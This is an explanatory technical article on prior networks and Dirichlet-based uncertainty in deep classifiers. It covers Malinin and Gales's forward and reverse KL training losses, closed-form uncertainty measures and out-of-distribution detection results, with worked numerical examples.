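# Prior networks and Dirichlet-based uncertainty in deep classifiers

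## What a classifier's probabilities leave out

A prior network is a neural-network classifier that outputs a probability distribution over class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs only the class probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced the method in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. It is meant to distinguish inputs that really could belong to more than one class from inputs unlike anything in the training data, since the two look alike in an ordinary classifier's output. The distribution is nearly always a Dirichlet, a standard family from Bayesian statistics. Prior networks are one type of Dirichlet-based classifier. Another type, evidential deep learning, also appeared in 2018.

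Dirichlet-based methods are attractive because one network, run once, produces uncertainty estimates that otherwise require several separately trained networks. Critics object that training data contain labels but no record of how uncertain a network should be about them, so the designer has to specify that uncertainty by hand. They argue that the resulting estimates reflect the designer's choices more than any shortage of data.

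### One point on the simplex

A classifier ends in a list of raw scores, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities π:

πₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax classifier's outputs are positive and add up to one, so they form a probability vector. The set of all probability vectors over K classes is the simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle puts all the probability on one class, the centre gives every class a third, and the midpoint of a side splits the probability evenly between two classes. The classifier maps each input to exactly one point in the simplex.

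An output near a corner of the probability simplex looks confident, but that confidence is sometimes unwarranted. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and found that it gave random noise images an average top-class probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax. A small increase in one logit shifts a lot of probability, so the network rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes, even for nonsense inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce two confident errors on photographs, which the network EfficientNet misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and "stone wall" at 88%.

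Low-confidence outputs are a problem too, because the same probabilities can arise for different reasons. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the example of two classes whose training examples form two overlapping clusters. If the network outputs 50/50 for a new input, the input may lie in the overlap, where even a perfect classifier would output 50/50, or it may lie in a region with no training data, where the 50/50 is an accident of extrapolation.

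A single point on the simplex gives a probability for each class but not how certain that probability is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili puts 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can settle the meaning of the word, while nothing can settle the coin flip in advance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also quote a weather example, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on hardly any data.

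The source of a classifier's uncertainty matters when the system can refuse to answer, pass the case to a person, or ask for more labelled data. More labels help with unfamiliar inputs but don't make a coin toss more predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source may be irrelevant when a system must decide at once, as Bayesians often argue.

### Data, model and distributional uncertainty

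Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from overlap between classes or noise in the labels, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. Malinin and Gales divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty and distributional uncertainty. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which parameter values the network should have, given a finite training set. Distributional uncertainty arises when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

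Bayesian statistics has no separate place for the distributional kind. A Bayesian classifier averages its predictions over all parameter settings θ, weighting each by how well the training data D support it:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The first factor carries data uncertainty and the second carries model uncertainty. An input far from the training data shows up only indirectly, because parameter settings that agree on the training data may disagree out there. Bayesian methods therefore count distributional uncertainty as a part of model uncertainty. Malinin and Gales give it a term of its own by inserting a layer between the parameters and the label:

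P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

The new middle factor, p(π | x, θ), is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over points of the simplex, each of which is a distribution over classes. To keep the computation tractable, Malinin and Gales then replace p(θ | D) with one trained set of parameters. Ulmer and colleagues observe that this step gives up the usual Bayesian estimate of model uncertainty. The network can then express epistemic uncertainty only through the spread of the middle factor.

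The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than their definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when the learner sees one measurement may separate cleanly once it sees a second, so aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only for a fixed description of the input. Epistemic uncertainty, meanwhile, may not shrink with more data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) notes that models may go on disagreeing far from the data even with unlimited data, because the data source never produces inputs there. The paper still calls this uncertainty "epistemic" for lack of a better name. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention that shifts with the model class and the features. That seems right, and it means that any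 claim to have separated the two kinds holds relative to a particular learning problem.

### An ensemble as a cloud of points

A deep ensemble is the most common way to obtain a second-order distribution without designing one. An engineer trains M copies of the same network from different random starting weights and runs all of them on each input. Each copy returns one point on the simplex. The points should gather in one corner for a familiar, clear-cut input and scatter for an unfamiliar one. If the input lies where classes overlap, they should gather near the middle, because all the networks give those classes similar probabilities.

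The Shannon entropy of a prediction π, H[π] = −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ, is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average of the members' own entropies measures data uncertainty. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information between the label and the choice of ensemble member, which researchers use as the score for epistemic uncertainty.

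If two networks both output (½, ½), the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, the average entropy of the two outputs is also 0.693, and the mutual information is zero. If one network outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the averaged prediction is still (½, ½) and the total is still 0.693, but each output has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.693. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces these quantities back through active learning, the study of which examples to label next, to work on experimental design from 1956.

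Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though the ensembles' lead narrows once rival methods and the ensemble members are put on an equal footing for calibration, the match between stated probability and actual accuracy. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, memory and storage of one. Five members are common, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual range at five to ten. They warn that so few points undersample parts of the simplex, which hurts the epistemic estimate most. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) considers the computing requirements impractical for real-time systems and for large models.

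Malinin and Gales proposed training one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, from which an ensemble's set of predictions might have been drawn. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of petal measurements from three species of iris. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks and a single Dirichlet-based network, then tested both on a point roughly equidistant from the three species and far from all of them. The ensemble leaned towards two of the species, while the Dirichlet network spread its density almost evenly over the triangle of possible class probabilities. The example shows what the method aims to do, but one small dataset and a few chosen points are weak evidence that it succeeds elsewhere.

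### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every point of the simplex. It has K positive concentration parameters α₁, α₂ and so on, one per class:

Dir(π | α) = [Γ(α₀) / Πₖ Γ(αₖ)] · Πₖ πₖ^(αₖ − 1), with α₀ = Σₖ αₖ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and the bracket only makes the density integrate to one. The mean of the distribution has coordinates αₖ/α₀. The sum α₀ is called the precision, and the larger it is, the more tightly the density clusters around the mean. When every αₖ equals 1, the density is constant, so all class distributions are equally likely under this flat Dirichlet. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the edges and corners.

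The tutorial *A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* explains the Dirichlet's parameters using a loaded die. If the prior over the die's unknown face probabilities is a Dirichlet, then after N rolls Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet, whose parameters are the old ones plus the number of times each face came up. With a flat prior, Dir(1,1,1) describes a three-sided die before any rolls, and Dir(100,100,100) describes it after 297 rolls with 99 of each face. Most images occur once or never in a training set, so a network has no such counts for a new image and has to produce the parameters by generalising from other images.

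An ordinary classifier can output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution with little change. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for class k, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the mean but multiplies all the parameters by the same factor. For example, adding 4.6 to each of three zero logits turns Dir(1,1,1) into about Dir(100,100,100). Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the mean, so it leaves the precision (the sum of the parameters) undetermined, and prior networks need a loss of their own.

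Malinin and Gales want the network's output to have a sharp peak in one corner for a clear-cut input, a sharp peak at the centre where classes overlap, and a flat density for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one drawn from a different source than the training data. These shapes are goals, and Ulmer and colleagues stress that ordinary training does not encourage them. Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet family for its tractable formulas, but they also named alternatives, such as mixtures of several Dirichlets.

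### Uncertainty measures in closed form

Tractable here means that every quantity an ensemble estimates from a handful of points has an exact formula. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean. The data uncertainty is the expected entropy of a point drawn from the Dirichlet:

E[H] = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, and between whole numbers its differences are short sums of fractions. Subtracting the expected entropy from the total gives the mutual information between the label y and the class distribution π:

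I[y, π] = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ln(αₖ/α₀) − ψ(αₖ + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)]

The flat Dirichlet over three classes, Dir(1,1,1), has mean (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its total uncertainty, the entropy of that mean, is ln 3 = 1.099 nats. The expected entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = ½ + ⅓ = 0.833, which leaves a mutual information of 0.265. Dir(100,100,100) has the same mean and total uncertainty, but its expected entropy is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.095, so its mutual information is only 0.003. A softmax classifier would output the same probabilities in both cases.

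There is also a measure that looks at the density directly. Differential entropy is the continuous counterpart of Shannon entropy, and it can be negative:

h = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1)[ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀)]

These are the values, in nats, for four Dirichlets over three classes:

| Dirichlet | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
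| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | −4.52 |
| Dir(100, 1, 1) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
| Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.099 | 0.255 | 0.844 | −13.02 |

Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), in the last row, concentrates its density in the corners of the simplex, so a typical draw is nearly certain of one class, but which class varies from draw to draw. Its mutual information is three times that of the flat Dirichlet, while its differential entropy is by far the lowest in the table. The two measures therefore rank these two distributions in opposite orders, although both place the flat Dirichlet above Dir(100, 100, 100) and Dir(100, 1, 1).

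Wimmer and colleagues treat this as a defect of mutual information. They argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be largest for a flat distribution, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, attributes the dispute to the definition of epistemic uncertainty. If only two candidate models remain and they are certain of different answers, uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement but close to its minimum when defined as the number of remaining models. The choice of measure matters in practice for prior networks, because training pushes their output for OOD inputs towards the flat Dirichlet, where differential entropy peaks but mutual information does not.

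The loss that does the pushing is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln p − ln q over points drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and between two Dirichlets with parameters α and β it too has a closed form:

KL = ln Γ(α₀) − ln Γ(β₀) + Σₖ [ln Γ(βₖ) − ln Γ(αₖ)] + Σₖ (αₖ − βₖ)[ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀)]

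The divergence depends heavily on the order of its arguments. It is 3.8 nats from Dir(100,100,100) to the flat Dirichlet and 114 nats in the other direction. Differential entropy equals a constant minus the divergence from the network's Dirichlet to the flat one.

### Detection tasks and AUROC

Test sets have no ground-truth labels for epistemic uncertainty, so researchers test uncertainty scores indirectly, on two tasks that Hendrycks and Gimpel helped to standardise. In misclassification detection, the score should identify the test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers mix the test set with inputs from another source, and the score should identify which inputs came from that source.

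The usual metric for both is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an OOD input, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it requires no threshold, and a badly scaled score can still do well. The MNIST network that gave noise an average probability of 91% separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher.

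AUROC does not change when positives become rarer, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which does. The choice of out-of-distribution data matters at least as much. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper text, distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

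## Prior networks: training with a sharp target and a flat target

Malinin and Gales start from the problem that the designer of a Bayesian classifier cannot directly control how much its predictions scatter. The designer wants them to cluster for inputs like the training data and scatter for inputs unlike them. But the designer chooses a prior distribution over the network's weights and a method for approximating the posterior, and sees how much the predictions scatter only after training. Choosing a prior and an approximation that give the right scatter is hard in a network with tens of millions of weights. Malinin and Gales instead propose that the network itself output the distribution over class probabilities, so that the designer can train it directly towards the wanted shapes.

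Malinin's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment* (2019), illustrates the problem. Bayesian methods for neural networks usually assume "priors of convenience", such as an independent Gaussian on every weight, and nothing guarantees that these produce the wanted scatter. Ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting weights are no easier to control. Malinin trained ten such networks on a toy problem with three well-separated classes. The networks agreed near the training data. Outside it, they disagreed close to the class boundaries but agreed again farther away, even though those inputs were unlike anything in the training set. Monte Carlo dropout, which requires less computation, switches off random units at test time and treats repeated runs as an ensemble. It behaved the same way.

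*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still describes choosing a prior on the weights, and understanding what it implies for the network's function, as a major challenge. A method that offers poor control in theory can still work well in practice, though. Gillis and Trappenberg give deep ensembles their top rating for detecting OOD inputs and rate Dirichlet-based networks between medium and high. These ratings are qualitative and draw on studies with different datasets and architectures, but they suggest that the stronger practical argument for prior networks is that they need less computation.

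Training on deliberately unfamiliar inputs predates prior networks. Malinin, Gales and two colleagues did it in 2017 for a regression network that graded spoken English, and Kimin Lee and colleagues did it for classifiers in 2018. Lee's classifiers learned to spread their probability evenly over the classes on OOD inputs. This distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from clear-cut ones, but not from inputs where the classes overlap, which also get evenly spread probabilities. A prior network applies the same training method to the distribution over class probabilities, which can have different shapes for unfamiliar inputs and for inputs where the classes overlap.

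### From three levels to one set of weights

In the three-level integral that Malinin and Gales use, P(y | π) represents data uncertainty, p(π | x, θ) distributional uncertainty and p(θ | D) model uncertainty. For a given set of weights θ, an ordinary classifier returns a single point f(x, θ) on the simplex, so p(π | x, θ) = δ(π − f(x, θ)), where δ denotes a distribution with all its mass at one point. The integral over π then equals P(y | x, θ), and the formula reduces to the usual Bayesian average over weights. A prior network instead gives p(π | x, θ) some width, so that it can represent distributional uncertainty.

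What the formula reveals depends on the order of integration. Integrating over π first leaves only the average prediction for each θ, and the width of the middle factor disappears. An engineer would then have to compare ensemble members again to find out why a prediction is uncertain. Integrating over θ first keeps the width:

p(π | x, D) = ∫ p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the distribution from which an ensemble's points are samples. Bayesian methods produce it implicitly, and Malinin and Gales want to write it down explicitly. The integral over the weights is intractable, which is why they replace the posterior with the trained weights θ̂:

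p(θ | D) = δ(θ − θ̂), so p(π | x, D) ≈ p(π | x, θ̂)

A prior network uses a point estimate of the weights θ and predicts a distribution over the class probabilities π, whereas an ensemble uses several settings of θ, each predicting a single π. Malinin and Gales assume that the point estimate is good enough, given suitable regularisation and enough training data. If the training set is small and many different weight settings fit it equally well, the approximation ignores the resulting uncertainty about θ.

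An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Malinin and Gales's paper objected that this step removes the hierarchy the paper had just built up, and concluded that "there is very little to do with Bayes here". That is a fair description of the 2018 experiments, because neither training nor testing uses a posterior over weights. The framework does allow for one. Malinin and Gales define a further measure, the mutual information between π and θ, which requires training several prior networks, but they report results only from single networks.

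Prior networks get their name from the Dirichlet, which is a "prior" in the sense that it is a distribution over the class probabilities from which the label is drawn. In a footnote to his thesis, Malinin writes that "Posterior Network" would have been a more appropriate name. A different Dirichlet-based method took that name in 2020.

### Why the labels cannot set the precision

Cross-entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so it does not train the precision to be high for familiar inputs or low for unfamiliar ones. A standard softmax classifier does have a precision, the sum of its exponentiated logits, but its value is a by-product of training.

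Malinin gives a more general reason. Each label is a sample from a distribution over classes, whereas the precision describes a distribution over such distributions, so the training data contain no information about how concentrated the Dirichlet should be. In a prior network, the designer has to supply that information by specifying a target Dirichlet for every training input.

### The 2018 loss, term by term

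The loss combines two tasks, one for familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs:

L(θ) = E_in[ KL( Dir(π | β) ‖ Dir(π | α) ) ] + E_out[ KL( Dir(π | 1) ‖ Dir(π | α) ) ]

Here α is the network's output for the input x, β is a sharp target that depends on the label, and 1 is a vector of ones, the parameters of the flat Dirichlet. E_in averages over the labelled training set and E_out over a set of OOD inputs. Both terms are forward KL divergences, with the target first. Malinin and Gales reversed the order in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) because the forward version is a poor training objective where classes overlap.

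The sharp target has two ingredients, a precision β₀ and a mean m, with βₖ = β₀mₖ. The designer sets the precision by hand. Malinin and Gales used 1000 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and for SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, they used 100. The mean comes from the label. Ideally it would put all the probability on the labelled class, but then every other class would have a concentration parameter of zero, which a Dirichlet does not allow. The target would also become an infinitely narrow spike, and Malinin and Gales report that such targets make the loss hard to optimise. So they smooth it:

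mₖ = 1 − (K − 1)ε for the labelled class, and mₖ = ε for every other class

With ten classes, a precision of 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, the target has a parameter of 91 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others. Malinin interprets a target of this form as the result of Bayes' rule. A flat prior updated with 90 observations of the labelled class gives Dir(91, 1, …, 1). The training set contains only one label for the image, so the designer has invented the other 89 observations.

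Smoothing also adds uncertainty to the target. The target's mean is 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats, against a maximum of 2.30. A network that matched the target perfectly would assign that much total uncertainty to even the clearest image in the dataset. A smaller ε lowers this entropy but brings the target closer to the spike that is hard to learn. Malinin and Gales mention that taking the target means from a separately trained teacher network would also avoid the spike, but they did not pursue this.

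The flat target needs no tuning, since all its parameters equal 1. Malinin and Gales justify it by the principle of insufficient reason, which here means treating all class distributions as equally likely when there are no grounds for preferring any of them. A flat Dirichlet's precision equals the number of classes, K, so precision alone doesn't determine whether a target is flat or sharp. With 100 classes, the flat target has a precision of 100, the same as the sharp target for CIFAR-10.

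Malinin and Gales also allow cross-entropy as an auxiliary loss on the familiar inputs, which can improve classification without affecting the precision. They gave it a weight of 1 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and left it out for MNIST. The prior networks made slightly more classification errors than plain networks, 0.6% against 0.4% on MNIST and 8.5% against 8.0% on CIFAR-10.

A small example with three classes shows what the KL terms add. Suppose the sharp target is Dir(100, 1, 1). These are the losses, in nats, for four possible outputs:

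| Network output | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy for label 1 | KL from the sharp target | KL from the flat target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Dir(10, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2.13 | 15.5 |
| Dir(100, 1, 1) | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0 | 140 |
| Dir(1000, 10, 10) | 0.980 | 0.020 | 7.94 | 1413 |

The last three outputs give the same class probabilities, so cross-entropy does not distinguish between them. The KL divergence from the sharp target does, and it is zero only at the precision the designer chose. An output that is too sharp gives a larger divergence than a flat one, so the loss penalises outputs that are sharper than the target as well as those that are flatter.

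The two terms also differ greatly in scale. A flat output for a familiar input gives a loss of 6.56 nats, while the sharp output Dir(100, 1, 1) for an OOD input gives a loss of 140 nats. Malinin and Gales add the terms with equal weight, and the reviewer who had questioned the Bayesian framing pointed out that they gave no justification for this. The weighting matters because, with a gap this large, OOD inputs can dominate the loss early in training. Malinin later put an explicit weight on the OOD term in his thesis.

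### Choosing the unfamiliar inputs

The second term needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has samples of everything a classifier might receive. Malinin and Gales suggest either generating artificial inputs at the edge of the training data or using a different real dataset.

The extra training inputs for MNIST came from a fitted factor analysis model, which describes each image as a linear combination of hidden factors, 50 in this case, plus noise. The variance of the factors was increased so that the samples landed near the border of the region that real digits occupy. The extra inputs for SVHN were photographs from CIFAR-10, and those for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The extra data also had a regularising effect, and the prior networks needed less dropout than the plain ones.

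Malinin explains that the inputs given the flat target should lie close to the in-distribution training data, because the network has to learn a boundary around that data and distant examples would constrain that boundary only loosely. For a toy problem, he can surround the data with a thin shell of artificial points. He calls constructing suitable data for real tasks an open research question.

Another NeurIPS reviewer called this dependence a major assumption of Malinin and Gales's method. What counts as out-of-distribution is often unclear and depends on the application. In speech recognition, the reviewer wrote, it could mean another language, words outside the vocabulary or an unknown kind of noise. The reviewer added that detection performance varies a great deal with the definition, and asked how the method would compare with the baselines as the unfamiliar data became harder to tell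 from the familiar data.

An appendix to the published paper has a partial answer. Malinin and Gales tested the MNIST network on SEMEION, another set of handwritten digits, which differs mainly in that its digits fill the whole image. The prior network separated SEMEION from MNIST with an AUROC of 99.7%, against 92.9% for a plain network. The gap was small for the less similar SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, because the plain network already reached 98.9% and 99.5%. These tests vary the unfamiliar images at test time but keep the factor analysis samples as training inputs, so they don't show how much the results would change with different OOD training data, which the designer chooses.

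Later work has not removed prior networks' dependence on OOD training data. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the effectiveness of prior networks relies on how well the chosen outliers represent test inputs, which varies with the dataset. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), which applies prior networks to malware, also lists the need for OOD data among the challenges of training them. Suitable data is hard to get in malware detection because the unfamiliar inputs that matter most are programs nobody has written yet. Several other Dirichlet-based methods in Ulmer and colleagues' survey are trained without OOD data.

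### Two tests with overlapping classes

Malinin and Gales designed their first experiment to distinguish prior networks from methods that use only class probabilities. The data has three classes, each a Gaussian cluster, with centres equally far apart. The clusters are distinct when their standard deviation is 1 and overlap heavily when it is 4. In Malinin's thesis, which uses the same design, the average entropy of the true class probabilities is 0.002 nats for the distinct clusters and 0.706 for the overlapping ones, where the maximum is 1.099. Malinin and Gales trained a prior network with one hidden layer of 50 units on each version.

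When the classes were distinct, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities and the differential entropy of the Dirichlet were both low near the data and high elsewhere, so either could flag an unfamiliar point. When the classes overlapped, the entropy of the class probabilities was high both inside the data region and far away from it, which makes an ambiguous point look like an unfamiliar one. The differential entropy stayed low over the whole data region and high outside it. This is the behaviour the method is meant to produce, but the test was fairly easy because the network was trained on OOD points from the same space in which it was tested. The reviewer who doubted the Bayesian framing also complained that the experiment had no baseline.

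The second experiment repeats the idea on images. Malinin and Gales tested how well different scores separate MNIST digits from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. MNIST digits are easy to tell apart, so to create data uncertainty they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the inputs, both in training and in testing. The pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the noise is larger than the entire range of the signal. These are the AUROC values, in percent:

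| Network and score | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Without noise, every score separates the digits from the foreign characters well. With noise, the plain network's entropy score falls from 98.8% to 58.4%, not far above guessing, because the noisy digits look as ambiguous as the foreign characters. The prior network's entropy does no better, but its differential entropy score falls only from 100.0% to 99.8%. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that a second-order distribution can carry information that the class probabilities lack.

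The AUROC of 22.3% for mutual information is far below chance, so the score was usually higher for the noisy digits than for the OMNIGLOT characters. If the network had produced the intended shapes, a sharp peak for an ambiguous digit and a flat density for an OMNIGLOT character, mutual information would have ranked them correctly. A Dirichlet with parameters well below 1 would explain the numbers, since it combines high mutual information with very low differential entropy. Malinin later showed that the forward KL loss pushes networks towards this shape where classes overlap. The 99.8% therefore shows that the network told the two sources apart, but it probably did so without producing the shapes the method was meant to teach.

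Both experiments are small. A reviewer noted that the MNIST results, where the baselines already scored close to the maximum, had no error bars. The published paper adds an experiment on CIFAR-10, where the prior network again beat both baselines at detecting OOD images.

### What the designer has to assume

Five assumptions go into a prior network before it sees any data:

1. **A Dirichlet is the right family.** Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call the Dirichlet a strong distributional assumption. Once the mean is fixed, a Dirichlet has only one free number, the precision, so it cannot represent a network that is sure about the probability of one class and unsure how the rest divides among the others. Malinin himself was uncertain whether a Dirichlet could exactly reproduce the behaviour of an ensemble.

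2. **The right output for an unfamiliar input is flat.** The principle of insufficient reason supports this choice, but other targets are possible. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) argues that a flat target can leave OOD inputs indistinguishable from familiar inputs with high data uncertainty. It proposes parameters below 1 for OOD inputs, so that the density gathers in the corners of the simplex.

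3. **The designer knows how sharp the output for a familiar input should be.** The precision was 1000 for two datasets and 100 for the third, and within a dataset every training image got the same value, whether it was typical or unusual. Malinin suggests that a designer could set a lower value for a class with few examples, which would still be a decision made by hand.

4. **The OOD training set stands in for everything unfamiliar.** The network learns a boundary between two datasets, and the method relies on that boundary holding for inputs from neither of them.

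5. **One set of weights is enough.** The point estimate assumes that the training data determine the weights well enough for the alternatives not to matter. Where they do not, the uncertainty about the weights is missing from the output.

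## Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

In 2019 Malinin and Gales concluded that they had trained their first prior networks with the wrong loss. Where classes overlap, that loss pushes the network's Dirichlet into the corners of the simplex instead of producing the intended sharp peak near the middle. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence causes this, so *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* swaps them.

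### What the labels average to

An ordinary classifier can learn overlapping classes from plain labels because cross-entropy averages the labels correctly. If 100 nearly identical images carry 70 "cat" labels and 30 "dog" labels, each label alone pulls the output towards certainty in one class, but the average loss is lowest at the correct output, (0.7, 0.3). Image datasets usually have one label per image, so in practice the averaging is over similar images that the network cannot tell apart.

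In a prior network, each label comes with a whole Dirichlet as its target. The 2019 targets have the parameter s + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. The designer chooses s, which was 100 for CIFAR-10. Let Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) be the target for label c, P(c | x) the share of label c among inputs like x, and q the network's output. The average forward loss at x is

Σ_c P(c | x) · KL( Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ q )

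Each divergence is an average, over points drawn from the target, of the target's log density minus ln q. Only the ln q part depends on the network. The weighted sum over labels can therefore move inside the divergence:

Σ_c P(c | x) · KL( Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ q ) = KL( Σ_c P(c | x) Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ q ) + constant

The effective target is an arithmetic mixture of Dirichlets, with a peak in the corner of each class that occurs among the labels. When all the labels agree, there is only one peak and no harm is done. When they disagree, the mixture has several peaks and almost no density between them. A single Dirichlet can approximate that shape only with parameters below 1, which concentrate density in all the corners. Malinin notes in his thesis that this drives the precision below the number of classes.

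With the network's output in first place, the average loss becomes

Σ_c P(c | x) · KL( q ‖ Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ) = E_q[ ln q − Σ_c P(c | x) ln Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ]

The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, in which each target density has the exponent P(c | x). This is a geometric mixture. A Dirichlet density is itself a product of powers of the class probabilities, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the geometric mixture is again a Dirichlet, apart from a constant factor:

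Σ_c P(c | x) · KL( q ‖ Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ) = KL( q ‖ Dir(β̄) ) + constant, with β̄ = Σ_c P(c | x) β⁽ᶜ⁾

The new target's parameters are averages of the old ones, weighted by the probability of each label. With the 2019 targets, this gives β̄ₖ = s · P(k | x) + 1, which *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) also derives. This Dirichlet has a single peak at the true class probabilities. Its precision is s + K for every familiar input, however ambiguous, because the designer sets s to a constant.

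### A 50/50 input

With two classes, s = 100, and an input whose labels are split evenly between them, the targets are Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101). Minimizing the reverse KL divergence averages their parameters to give Dir(51, 51), which has a sharp peak at the midpoint, as intended.

Under forward KL, the best single Dirichlet is the one whose average values of ln π₁ and ln π₂ match those of the mixture. For a Dirichlet, the average of ln πₖ is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀). The average of ln π₁ is −0.010 under Dir(101, 1) and −5.197 under Dir(1, 101), so it is −2.604 under the mixture. By symmetry both parameters have the same value a, which satisfies

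ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = −2.604

The solution is a ≈ 0.211. The precision is then 0.42, while the flat target for OOD inputs has a precision of 2. These are the losses, averaged over the two labels, and the uncertainty scores for three possible outputs, in nats:

| Network output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(51, 51) | 192.6 | 66.8 | 0.005 | −1.59 |
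| Dir(1, 1) | 3.6 | 95.4 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Dir(0.211, 0.211) | 1.7 | 258 | 0.457 | −1.92 |

Under forward KL, the intended output, Dir(51, 51), has a loss of 193 nats, over a hundred times that of the corner-heavy output. This is because forward KL averages over points drawn from the targets, and nearly all of these lie close to a corner, where Dir(51, 51) has almost no density. Reverse KL ranks the three outputs in the opposite order. Its lowest value is 66.8 rather than zero because no single output can match two conflicting targets.

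Ulmer and colleagues annotate the derivation in their survey, but they report only as a claim that forward KL drives mass into the corners. The calculation supports this in the present case, since about 40% of the class distributions drawn from Dir(0.211, 0.211) give one class a probability of at least 99%.

The table shows the same pattern as the 2018 results on noisy MNIST digits. Under forward KL, an ambiguous in-distribution input has more than twice the mutual information of the flat target for OOD inputs, but a lower differential entropy.

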